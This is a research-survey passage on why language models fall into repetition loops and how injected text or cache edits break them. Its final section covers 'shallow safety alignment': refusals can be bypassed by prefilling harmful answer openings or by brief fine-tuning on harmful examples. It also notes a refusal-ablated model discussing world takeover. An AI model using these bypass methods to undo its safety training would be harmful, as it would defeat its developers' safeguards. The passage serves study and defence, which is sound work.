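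Sentences were rarely repeated back to back in the model's training data, a collection of Wikipedia articles where the rate was about 0.02%. Strings of randomly chosen tokens also became more probable with each copy, though more slowly than real sentences, which started from a higher probability. Even a strange phrase can therefore become a loop after enough copies.

The logit gap can keep growing after the probability levels off. A rise in log-odds from 6 to 8 moves the probability only from 0.9975 to 0.9997. The ceiling that Xu and colleagues saw is therefore compatible with the slow continued growth that Chen and Wang found.

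A similar effect appears in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a test on two models that listen and talk at the same time. Researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often each model said it over the next 20 seconds. The models repeated the word more when it had been inserted more times, so recent exposure alone can make a word recur.

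### How a network copies

The best-understood mechanism for copying relies on attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. At position $i$, a head compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$ from each position $j$ up to and including $i$. It turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the value vectors $v_j$:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

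where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later reaches the word "Michael" again, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Two heads in different layers can then produce "Jordan".

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Jordan" attends to the position before it. It writes into the residual stream at "Jordan" that the preceding token was "Michael".
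2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Michael" has a query that matches keys carrying this information, so it attends to "Jordan".
3. The induction head copies "Jordan" into the residual stream at the current position, which raises the logit of "Jordan" as the next token.

In a loop, every earlier copy of the repeated text is a match, and all the matches lead to the same next token. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises a theory that repetition sets in when induction heads contribute so much to the logits that they outweigh the other heads. It also describes "repetition neurons" in the MLPs, which are often downstream of induction heads and amplify the copying.

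The evidence is strongest in small models. In attention-only networks, removing induction heads damages the ability to pick up patterns from the context, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs. Copying may also be spread across many heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers removed heads one at a time, starting with the weakest copiers. Total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removal, so no small group of heads held most of it.

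### Copied loops and spontaneous loops

Induction heads need something to copy, so they can't fully explain how the first repetition begins. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested whether loops that arise on their own use the same machinery as loops copied from the prompt. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of sentences from a large text collection and decoded greedily. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, 82% of 16,000 openings ended in a loop. For each loop, the researchers then made a new prompt containing only the looping phrase, written twice. The original opening and the new prompt produced the same loop, so the researchers could compare the network's internal workings with the output held fixed.

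The model's confidence was high from the start in the spontaneous loops, but in the copied loops it started low and rose sharply around the second copy. Part of this difference comes from the experimental design, because only the spontaneous condition included the context in which the model had originally generated the repeated words.

The attention heads also behaved differently in the two kinds of loop. Mahaut and Franzon measured how much each head's output favoured the token that continued the loop over the strongest alternative. In spontaneous loops, most heads slightly favoured continuing and none strongly opposed it. In copied loops, a few heads accounted for most of the preference for continuing, while a growing number favoured the alternative. Two heads were active in both kinds, but in spontaneous loops they reached full strength only once the context held two identical copies of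 the repeated text. A loop that begins spontaneously may therefore turn into a copied one.

When the researchers switched to top-p sampling, nearly all the texts stayed repetitive at low values of $p$, but often with different wording. A model that stops repeating an exact phrase may therefore have moved to another loop. As the researchers added copies to the prompt, copied loops stayed close to the original phrase even at high values of $p$, while spontaneous loops varied more.

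The distinction may depend on model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of loop relied on the same two heads. Results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model were broadly consistent with those for the mid-sized model, but the researchers ran the larger model at reduced numerical precision, which could have affected the measurements.

### Attention on recent text

Reasoning models can get stuck before they start repeating themselves. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 700 problems that require long calculations or many nested steps. Loops of digits were common in all kinds of open models, but loops of whole statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. One 7-billion-parameter model fell into statement loops on 45% of the problems. These loops often followed a dead end, where the model wrote "But" or "Wait" and tried again.

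To track how loops form, the researchers averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. The sequence of clusters began to cycle while the sentences still differed in wording. A detector based on these activations flagged 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the text repeated. It also falsely flagged 24% to 34% of normal texts. Once the text repeated, the activations for the same word in successive cycles became almost identical.

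Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to a V-shaped attention pattern, concentrated on the first few tokens and the most recent ones. In their account, as repeated text fills the recent part of the context, it receives more attention and makes further repetition more likely. This explanation is plausible, but rising attention to repeated text is weak evidence for it, because that attention would rise anyway as more of the recent text became repetitive.

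*LoopGuard* tests the idea by deleting repeated text from the key-value cache. It observes that some attention heads lock onto the end of the text, while the cache keeps the repeated entries available at every step. When several signs of repetition coincide, the method deletes the repeated tail but keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of older text and some recent text from outside the loop. On prompts designed to cause loops in two models with one to two billion parameters, 93.5% to 100% of texts looped with the full cache, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with the deletions.

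Deleting cached text indiscriminately was much less effective. A version that pruned constantly still left 79.8% of texts looping. A common memory-saving policy that keeps the most-attended tokens made loops slightly more frequent, as expected if repeated tokens attract the attention. The full method intervened an average of 4.8 times per text, which suggests that signs of repetition often returned after the first deletion.

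### Single neurons and persistent directions

If a few components maintain a loop, changing them should end it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tests this on Google's Gemma 4 models, which loop when asked for long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. The researchers ranked neurons by how much each appeared to promote the loop token. In the smallest model, reversing the sign of one neuron's output cut the number of loops in 128 texts from 13 to zero.

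The researchers had chosen the neuron using those same 128 texts, and the edit was less effective on new ones. With new random seeds and mostly reworded prompts, it reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 texts, ending five and starting three. Edits to two larger models worked better. Silencing three neurons in the next-largest model cut loops from 18 to 2 in 96 held-out texts, and silencing 1,062 neurons in the largest cut them from 13 to 3. In the next-largest model, five random edits of the same size and type did worse than the chosen edit. In the largest, the chosen edit beat random ones only when the model reasoned before answering, and in a fourth model it was no better than random ones.

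These results don't identify a loop circuit. When the researchers repeated the ranking on other looping texts, the most important layer was never the one they had originally chosen, and the lists of top neurons overlapped little. In the smallest model, silencing the three strongest neurons left some loops running, apparently because other neurons could sustain them. With longer output limits, suppressing repetition in the two larger models often replaced exact loops with endless self-correction over facts the models still couldn't recall.

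Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, look at the path of the whole network instead of individual neurons. At each step they record the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens as a point in a high-dimensional space. They then calculate the fraction $C(\varepsilon)$ of pairs of points that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Over a suitable range of distances,

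$$C(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{d},$$

and the exponent $d$ is the correlation dimension. If points are spread evenly along a line, halving $\varepsilon$ halves the fraction, so $d=1$. On a flat surface it falls to a quarter, so $d=2$. In a perfect loop the path keeps revisiting the same few points, and the dimension falls towards zero.

In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the dimension stayed steady during normal text and dropped sharply when generation collapsed into repetition. It also fell when the researchers continually adjusted the temperature to keep uncertainty about the next token constant, so repetition isn't simply a result of falling uncertainty.

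Du and Tanaka-Ishii searched the value vectors in the cache for directions along which each vector closely resembled the one before, then weakened the components along those directions. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of 1,000-token texts that avoided collapse rose from 8% to 56%. Weakening the same number of random directions by the same amount worked less well, so the choice of directions matters. The main comparison used one opening passage and counted a text as a success if its dimension stayed above 8. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also report tests with other passages and models.

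Du and Tanaka-Ishii use terms from dynamical systems but caution that attractors are generally neither well defined nor directly observable in systems like these. They measure a narrowing of the states the model visits. They show that specific disturbances can prevent this narrowing, but they do not show that the model returns to a loop after a small disturbance.

### Training data or the trained network?

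Researchers also disagree about where the tendency to repeat comes from. Li, Lan and colleagues argue that it comes from the training text (*Repetition In Repetition Out*, 2023). They sorted the text in each of five datasets by how often two-word sequences recurred, divided it into six parts of equal word count, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, with over ten times as much repetition as the text they were trained on.

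Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Llama 2 7B had a repetition score of 48% before fine-tuning. Its score fell to 15% after fine-tuning on instructions whose own repetition score was 5.5%, but rose to 54% after fine-tuning on a set with a score of 10.3%. These two sets also differ in other ways, so the researchers ran a more direct test. They trained models on complete datasets while randomly blocking attention to repeated words, which greatly reduced repetition.

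This experiment shows that learning from repeated words contributes to loops. It doesn't rule out an explanation based on the network, because blocking attention to repeated words also removes the signal a network could use to learn copying. Both explanations could be correct, since repetition in the data may shape the induction heads, which then sustain the loops.

A census of 17 ready-made models by Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, asks whether the training text alone determines how a model repeats. It shows each model only the last two tokens and always takes the most likely next one:

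$$y_n = \arg\max_v \, P(v \mid y_{n-2},\, y_{n-1}).$$

The census runs this process from 96 randomly chosen pairs of tokens and counts how often it ends at a fixed point, here a token that keeps producing itself. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and were both trained on the Pile, a text dataset, but Pythia reached a fixed point from 43% of the starting pairs and GPT-Neo from 5%. The difference between the two families persisted as model size increased more than tenfold. Most models in both families tended to reach the newline token, but only the Pythia models tended to keep producing it.

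Models of similar size trained on the same text can therefore repeat in different ways. The census can't show why, because the model families also differ in details such as their training schedules and how they split text into tokens. It also can't refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training data and measured the result. Comparing Pythia with a version trained on de-duplicated text is inconclusive too. The fixed-point rate fell only from 46% to 43%, but the second model was trained for about one and a half passes over its smaller dataset, which reintroduced some repetition.

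The results also provide little evidence about loops in ordinary text. In a companion study, widening the window to 16 tokens reduced the fixed-point rate to zero in four of six models.

### Loops as exact fixed points

A model with a limited context window can enter an exact cycle. Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *Non-Halting Queries*, prove this for a model that reads only the latest $w$ tokens and always chooses the most likely next one. Suppose its output begins with $b$ other tokens and then repeats a cycle of $c$ tokens. If the cycle is still running when the output reaches $b+c+w$ tokens, it will never stop, because the window then holds exactly the same tokens as it did $c$ steps earlier and the model must choose the same next token again.

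This removes the earlier objection that a growing context can never return to a previous state, provided that the software drops the oldest token whenever it adds a new one. Each windowful of text is then a fixed point of the map that advances generation by one full cycle. The theorem doesn't show that the cycle is an attractor, because it doesn't cover what happens after a disturbance. The researchers also couldn't reach the required length in every model. GPT-4o's output stopped at 4,096 tokens, far short of its 128,000-token window.

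Above a temperature of zero, the guarantee holds only if the sampler can pick just one token at each step, as in a lock. Hammouri and colleagues used prompts built to induce cycles and raised the temperature from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cycled across the whole range, Claude 3 Opus only up to 0.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro only up to 0.2. Higher temperatures generally required more repetition in the prompt, which is consistent with self-reinforcement. In one GPT-4o run, the probability of the loop token dipped occasionally, but the dips became smaller and less frequent.

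### When repetition breaks down

When asked to repeat one word many times, some models eventually stop repeating it and drift into unrelated text. Researchers first described this in ChatGPT in 2023, where the drift sometimes exposed memorised training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trace the drift to attention sinks, which are positions that receive a large share of attention regardless of what the tokens there mean. The first token of a text is normally a sink. Each attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful.

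Llama 2 creates the attention sink in two stages. Heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so it attends to itself, which makes its activations distinctive. A neuron in an early MLP responds to these activations by writing very large values into the residual stream at the first token's position, and later layers attend strongly to that position.

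A long run of one word produces the same mark in the wrong place. Late in the run, almost all the other tokens are copies of the current one. Averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector back, so the result resembles a token attending only to itself. The text before the run has less influence as the run grows. With 20 earlier tokens, 1,000 repeats and equal weights, the earlier text receives about 2% of the attention. Yona and colleagues prove that the activations at the last position approach those of the word alone as the number of repeats grows.

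The sink neuron responds to each repeated word as if it began a new text. These words attract far too much attention, and the output drifts. The word itself is common, but a long run of it is unlikely in ordinary writing. The run also produces unnatural activations, with values that belong at the first position appearing at hundreds of later ones.

Two interventions support this account. Silencing the sink neurons reduced the oversized activations in four models. Holding one such neuron at its ordinary value after the first token let a model keep repeating a word in the examples shown, and changed benchmark scores by less than two percentage points. Creating false sinks took between 450 and 4,000 repeats, depending on the model, and some words never created them in Llama 2. The account doesn't explain why models output memorised text.

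A model that stops repeating one thing can later start repeating another. In one example, a Llama model drifted from a repeated word into prose about the 19th-century United States, then began repeating sentences from it.

### Which disturbances should end a loop

If induction heads sustain a loop, inserting a token that hasn't appeared earlier in the context should interrupt it, and a common token would work as well as a rare one. A token from elsewhere in the loop might restart the cycle at that point. Even after an interruption, the heads can match the next token that also appears in the loop, so a longer insertion that leads to a new subject should prevent a return to the loop better than a single odd token.

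Spontaneous loops depend on many attention heads and on the wider context, so interrupting the repeated phrase may only lead the model to repeat another one. Changing the subject should help more. When a model loops because its reasoning has reached a dead end, inserting random text should only delay the next attempt, but supplying a missing fact or a new approach could remove the cause of the loop.

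If attention to recent text maintains the loop, the length of an insertion should matter more, because a longer insertion displaces more of the repeated text from the part of the context that receives most attention. Deleting the repeated text should then work without any insertion. If persistent directions in the cache maintain the loop, a disturbance has to weaken those directions, and a random disturbance of the same size should often fail.

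Attention sinks lead to the opposite prediction for a single repeated word. The repetition should eventually break down on its own, and regularly inserting different words should delay the breakdown, because the attention heads would again have something else to attend to. One different word among a thousand copies would probably receive too little attention to make much difference.

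## Text injected into running loops

Kaplanski compared how well strange, irrelevant and fitting passages redirect a running loop. The loops were slower and less exact than word-for-word repetition.

### Loops with untouched twins

Each run begins with a short seed text, such as a philosophical question or a request for practical advice. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a short response, and software uses the response to build the next input. A standard run has 30 such steps. Kaplanski compared three rules for building the input:

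- The appending loop adds each response to a growing transcript, which the model must continue.
- The replacing loop discards everything except the latest response, which the model must rewrite.
- The dialogue loop also keeps a transcript, but labels the responses as turns by a curious user and a helpful agent.

In the standard version, the software keeps only the latest 12,000 characters of the transcript, or about 3,000 tokens.

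At step 15, Kaplanski injected one of three kinds of passage. The first was placeholder text made of random common English words, an unlikely sequence that contains no rare tokens. The second was an encyclopaedia-style paragraph on an unrelated topic. The third was fitting text, taken from the late steps of another run of the same loop started from a different seed. Kaplanski calls the fitting text "adversarial", but it was ordinary model output that nobody had optimised to attack the model.

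To record where a run ended up, Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of its transcript into a vector with an embedding model, which gives similar texts nearby vectors, and then assigned the vector to one of 12 clusters. In the appending loop, the clusters differ mainly in style, with sentimental stories in one and technical tutorials in another.

### Three ways to count a change

For every injected run $Z$, Kaplanski also made two untouched runs, $A$ and $B$, from the same seed text. If $C$ is the cluster in which a run ends, then raw switching, the background rate and net switching are

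$$S_{\text{raw}} = P(C_Z \neq C_A), \qquad S_0 = P(C_A \neq C_B), \qquad S_{\text{net}} = S_{\text{raw}} - S_0.$$

Lasting escape is a stricter measure. In its strictest form, the run must change cluster at the injection and still be in that new cluster at the end. With fitting text in the appending loop, and 200 runs at each dose, the three measures gave very different results:

| Injected tokens | Raw switching | Net switching | Lasting escape (strict) |
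|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Raw switching reached 50% at about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences, but the background rate was already 34.7%. The largest effect above that background was about 32 percentage points. The 40-token estimate is imprecise (95% interval 8.5 to 242 tokens) because the seed texts came from only five groups, which responded differently.

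Lasting escape was even less common. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. By the end, 32 were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved somewhere else. Counting only final disagreements would hide these returns and onward moves.

The response to larger doses was gradual. Kaplanski's fitted curve for raw switching at a dose of $D$ tokens is

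$$S_{\text{raw}}(D) \approx 0.28 + \frac{0.41}{1+(36/D)^{1.16}}.$$

The curve reaches a tenth of its total rise at about 5 tokens and nine tenths at about 240. An attractor-like state should end more abruptly, though the average may hide sharp switches. In one group of seed texts, the switching rate rose from 10% at 20 tokens to 90% at 200, but it fell back to 50% at 400, and the group had only ten runs per dose.

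### What the loop remembers

In the standard appending loop, new text pushes the injected passage out of the transcript within 10 to 15 steps, so Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history kept. Under a looser definition, a run counts as a lasting escape if it changes cluster at the injection and ends anywhere outside its original cluster. At 400 tokens, the share of runs that escaped in this sense rose from about 36% with limited memory to 53% with the full history. At 1,500 tokens, it reached 79%.

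The strict measure reached 51% at 1,500 tokens but fell to 32% at 2,000. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the figure for 2,000 tokens rose to 46%, so the dip was probably temporary.

The high-dose figures overstate the injection's effect. Each cluster is assigned from 4,000 characters of text, and a 1,500-token passage is about 6,000 characters long. The cluster assigned immediately after the injection is therefore based only on the injected text and is almost certain to change. The final cluster is more informative because it is based only on text the model wrote. But runs without an injection can also change clusters, so some of the 79% would have ended in a different cluster anyway.

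Keeping the full history also makes it harder to tell whether a run has entered a new attractor-like state, because the injected passage is still in the input at the end and may be sustaining that state.

In the replacing loop, an effect of the update rule can easily be mistaken for a property of the model. Between 94% and 100% of injected runs ended in a different cluster from the matching run without an injection, whatever the passage contained, but in this loop the injected passage becomes the entire next input. When Kaplanski then showed the model fitting text for one step but stored only the model's own response, switching fell to between 12% and 32%.

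The same change in the appending loop reduced switching from 54% to 40% with 80 tokens, and from 70% to 36% with 200. Both lower rates are close to the 35% background rate, which suggests that injected text causes much more switching if it stays in the context than if the model processes it only once.

Varied text seems to disrupt loops more than repeated text does. Kaplanski compared one passage repeated to the required length with several passages joined together, using doses of 1,500 tokens or more and keeping the full history. The repeated passage permanently moved 54% to 58% of runs out of their original cluster, compared with 74% to 79% for the varied text. Kaplanski suggests that a loop recovers more easily from repeated content.

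### Strange text against fitting text

A smaller experiment compared the three kinds of passage, with 50 runs for each combination. The figures are for raw switching:

| Loop | Random words | Off-topic prose | Fitting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appending | 18% | 24% | 54% |
| Dialogue | 54% | 76% | 60% |

In the appending loop, neither random words nor off-topic prose had a detectable effect. Their switching rates were both below the 35% background rate, but that rate comes from a separate experiment with its own clusters, so the comparison is only approximate. Switching stayed between 22% and 26% as off-topic passages grew from 20 to 400 tokens. Fitting text also did better than the other two when Kaplanski grouped the texts with two other methods, one coarser and one based on density.

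Comparing random words with off-topic prose is the best test of whether strangeness ends loops, because both are irrelevant to the loop but only the random words form an unlikely sequence. If strangeness ended loops, the random words should have worked better than the prose. They did slightly worse, though the difference is within the margin of error. Kaplanski did not inject rare tokens, so the result doesn't rule out that they have a special effect.

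It is less clear why fitting text worked. Its style matched the loop's, but it also came from a run that had settled in a different cluster, so it may have steered the model towards that cluster as well as interrupting the loop. Testing fitting text from the same cluster would help to separate these two explanations, because it would interrupt the run without steering the model towards a different cluster.

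Kaplanski suggests that injected text competes with the text already in the transcript. If so, the chance of switching depends on how much of the context points towards another cluster, and irrelevant text has little effect however long it is. This fits the finding that adding more off-topic prose barely changed the chance of switching, while adding more relevant text raised it.

### Why the dialogue loop moves so easily

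In the dialogue loop, five tokens of neutral text were enough for 62% raw switching. A plausible reason is that a dialogue obliges the model to answer the latest turn. A model continuing a transcript can ignore an irrelevant paragraph, but in a conversation it is likely to respond to an irrelevant remark, and its response then shapes the next turn. Kaplanski found that the dialogue clusters reflect what the speakers are doing, such as coaching or giving reassurance, and concluded that recent turns largely determine the clusters.

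Much of the switching could also be chance. The 35% background rate comes from the appending loop, and untouched dialogues may disagree more often than that. If the injected text were responsible, larger injections should produce more switching, but the rate was 70% at 20 tokens and 58% at 400.

The dialogue loop's final cluster was also hard to predict. Using the text at step 10, a classifier identified the final cluster in 34% of dialogues, compared with 73% of appending runs, when tested on groups of seed texts excluded from its training. The dialogue loop therefore failed the 70% test in Kaplanski's checklist for attractor-like states. If a loop hasn't settled, changing where it ends doesn't show that an attractor-like state has been disrupted.

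The effect of injection timing is ambiguous in the same way. Eighty neutral tokens produced 78% switching when injected at step 15 but only 52% at step 25. Kaplanski interprets this as dialogues becoming more committed over time, but the drop could also occur because a late injection leaves only a few steps for the two runs to diverge.

All these findings come from one author and mainly from one model. A partial repeat on GPT-4.1 nano, also from OpenAI, found broadly the same types of loop but did not remeasure the doses. In the appending loop, a switch between two of the 12 standard clusters may be a move within a single basin, because a density-based method found only one or two large groups there.

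Kaplanski did not study refusals or exact repetition. In an exact loop, each copy makes another copy more likely, so the amount of injected text needed to end the loop could be quite different.

### Paraphrase cycles

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) studies loops in which a model's output is fed back to it as input. The paper sorts them into loops that converge, loops that alternate and loops that keep wandering. The same model can produce all three kinds, depending on the prompt.

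Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied alternating loops in detail. They had eight models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. To measure this, the researchers used the edit distance $d$ between two texts, scaled so that identical texts score 0 and completely different ones score 1. For a series of $M$ texts $T_1, \dots, T_M$, the periodicity score is

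the average similarity between texts two rounds apart:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{k=1}^{M-2} \big[\,1 - d(T_k, T_{k+2})\,\big].$$

Perfect alternation between two texts gives a score of 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. These scores are high, given that a text and its direct paraphrase typically differ by 0.68.

The two-step cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random in each round. It also persisted in another test where they alternated between four models, so it isn't particular to one model. At higher temperatures, the cycle continued until the output became nonsense.

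Editing 5% of the text after each round weakened the cycle but did not end it. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

After the first round, the models themselves mostly replaced words with synonyms, so a few more synonyms hardly disturbed the process. Swapping words changed the sentence structure, which the models otherwise tended to keep. This difference could explain the result without strangeness playing a role, even though swapped words make an unlikely sequence and synonyms leave normal prose. The edits may also have lowered the score directly by making the compared texts less alike.

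Some changes to the procedure had effects of a similar size. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. In the main experiment, the software generated ten paraphrases in each round and kept the most probable one, which makes a repeating pattern more likely. Choosing one at random instead reduced the periodicity.

Repeated paraphrasing encourages a two-step cycle. A text is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so a model can follow the instruction by returning to the earlier version. When Wang and colleagues required each version to differ from the previous two, the models moved to a three-step cycle. The instruction therefore sets the cycle's length, and changing the instruction had a clearer effect than any of the small edits.

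### Models talking to copies of themselves

Conversations between models can also settle into patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When both debaters were copies of the same model, the conversations began in a shared region of the embedding space and then moved towards regions typical of each model. This also happened when both copies had neutral roles, and runs with different random seeds ended in similar regions.

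Their numerical score for the separation between these regions is less convincing than the plots and repeated runs. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's responses. Ko and Geiping treat a value above one as evidence of separation, but the average distance already includes the spread of both sets of responses, so the score exceeds one even when the sets overlap completely.

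Pairing two different models is like continually injecting fluent text into each, and it can change where their conversation settles. On average, the two models' final responses were 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended no closer.

Other reports describe conversations without such comparisons. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to sparse, symbolic messages. Anthropic called this pattern "spiritual bliss". *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many exchanges between two different models became repetitive and stayed that way. The study limited each message to 50 tokens and left outside intervention for future work.

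In informal experiments from 2026, two copies of GPT-5.2 that were asked to talk about climbing drifted into technical procedures and then into an endless loop. In a separate conversation, their system prompt had an instruction to avoid their usual habit of designing systems. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 they were building a branching decision system.

Such transcripts show that a pattern recurs and persists, but not why. The whole conversation stays in the context, so each copy has a growing set of examples to imitate. Measuring how often the models return to a pattern, or how large a disturbance they need to leave it, requires injecting text at a chosen moment and comparing the result with an identical conversation that has no injection. The experiments also used few conversations, and their similar open-ended prompts may have encouraged similar endings.

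Another informal experiment from 2026 tested whether a model's tendency to refuse affects these patterns. It compared 50-turn conversations between copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B with conversations between copies of a version altered to remove refusals. When free to choose any subject, both versions drifted towards blissful farewells. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still tell the two versions apart about 80% of the time.

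When the opening prompt invited scheming or harm, the original model soon raised safety concerns, while the altered one discussed how to take over the world. The farewell pattern doesn't seem to depend on the tendency to refuse. The other differences are harder to interpret because the alteration may have changed more than refusals.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested more directly how these conversations affect safety. They had copies of a model exchange 60 messages, then ran safety tests on the model with the conversation still in its context. Safety training probably includes few or no long conversations of this kind. If that unfamiliarity were enough to weaken refusals, the models should have given more unsafe answers.

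Instead, they gave safe answers more often than without the conversation, and their answers were safest after conversations that had reached the spiritual bliss pattern. The content of those conversations may explain the improvement, since a prompt about mindfulness and care also made answers safer.

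## Where in a response safety training acts

Most refusals are recognisable from their first few words. If safety training changed only those words, a small disturbance at the start of a reply could turn a refusal into an answer without having to push the model out of a stable state. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and called the pattern they found "shallow safety alignment".

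### Comparing two models token by token

Qi and colleagues compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma model of similar size, with their base models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training.

1. The researchers took 330 harmful requests from a safety benchmark and used a model stripped of its safeguards to write a harmful answer to each.
2. At each position $k$ in an answer, they gave both models the request $x$ and the answer's earlier tokens $y_{<k}$, and recorded the probability each model assigned to every possible next token $v$.
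3. They measured how far the two sets of probabilities differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. They averaged the results over the answers and plotted them against position.

The divergence at position $k$ is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 2.2. If the chat model gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is only about 0.02. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

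Starting a base model's replies with a refusal is enough to make the model look much safer. Without a supplied opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its replies with "I apologize" reduced the share to 14.4%, and starting them with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the share fell from 85.4% to 14.1% and 1.0%, respectively. In ordinary writing, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, so a model trained to predict text tends to continue the refusal.

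Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If the first factor is zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor stays at one. To see what happens after the first token, the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. It produced harmful content in 42% of cases after 5 supplied tokens, 56% after 20 and 57% after 40. The rate levels off well below 100%, which suggests that the original training had some effect beyond the opening.

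As a remedy, the researchers trained the model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it abruptly followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. After this training, the model gave harmful continuations in 2.8% of cases when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and in 4.5% when given 40. Its win rate on a general instruction-following test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

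The recovery training also raised the divergence at later positions in the same texts. The original decline therefore can't be due only to the rest of a text being easy for any competent model to predict.

Further training on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety. In the original Llama model, six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens changed most. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty on changes, mainly to the first five tokens. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. This is stronger evidence than the divergence curve because it shows that protecting the opening preserves most of the safe behaviour.

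### Other models and training formats

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) finds a similar decline when it compares Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These models come from different releases, so safety training may not account for the whole gap. The training also shifted preferences about style and structure across the vocabulary, so the divergence reflects more than safety.

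Other training formats can spread the change from safety training beyond the first few tokens of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model assess a request before it produces a token that states the decision. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and very low divergence on general prompts. The concentration in the first few tokens therefore results from how developers train ordinary chat models to refuse.

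### Why the opening changes most

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly affects the start of a response because of the examples it uses. People who write example answers for the model don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

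Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training raises the probability $p$ of each token in the example by reducing the loss $-\ln p$. The slope of this loss with respect to the token's logit is $p-1$. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and a later word 0.95, the slopes have magnitudes of 0.99 and 0.05, so the later word contributes little to training.

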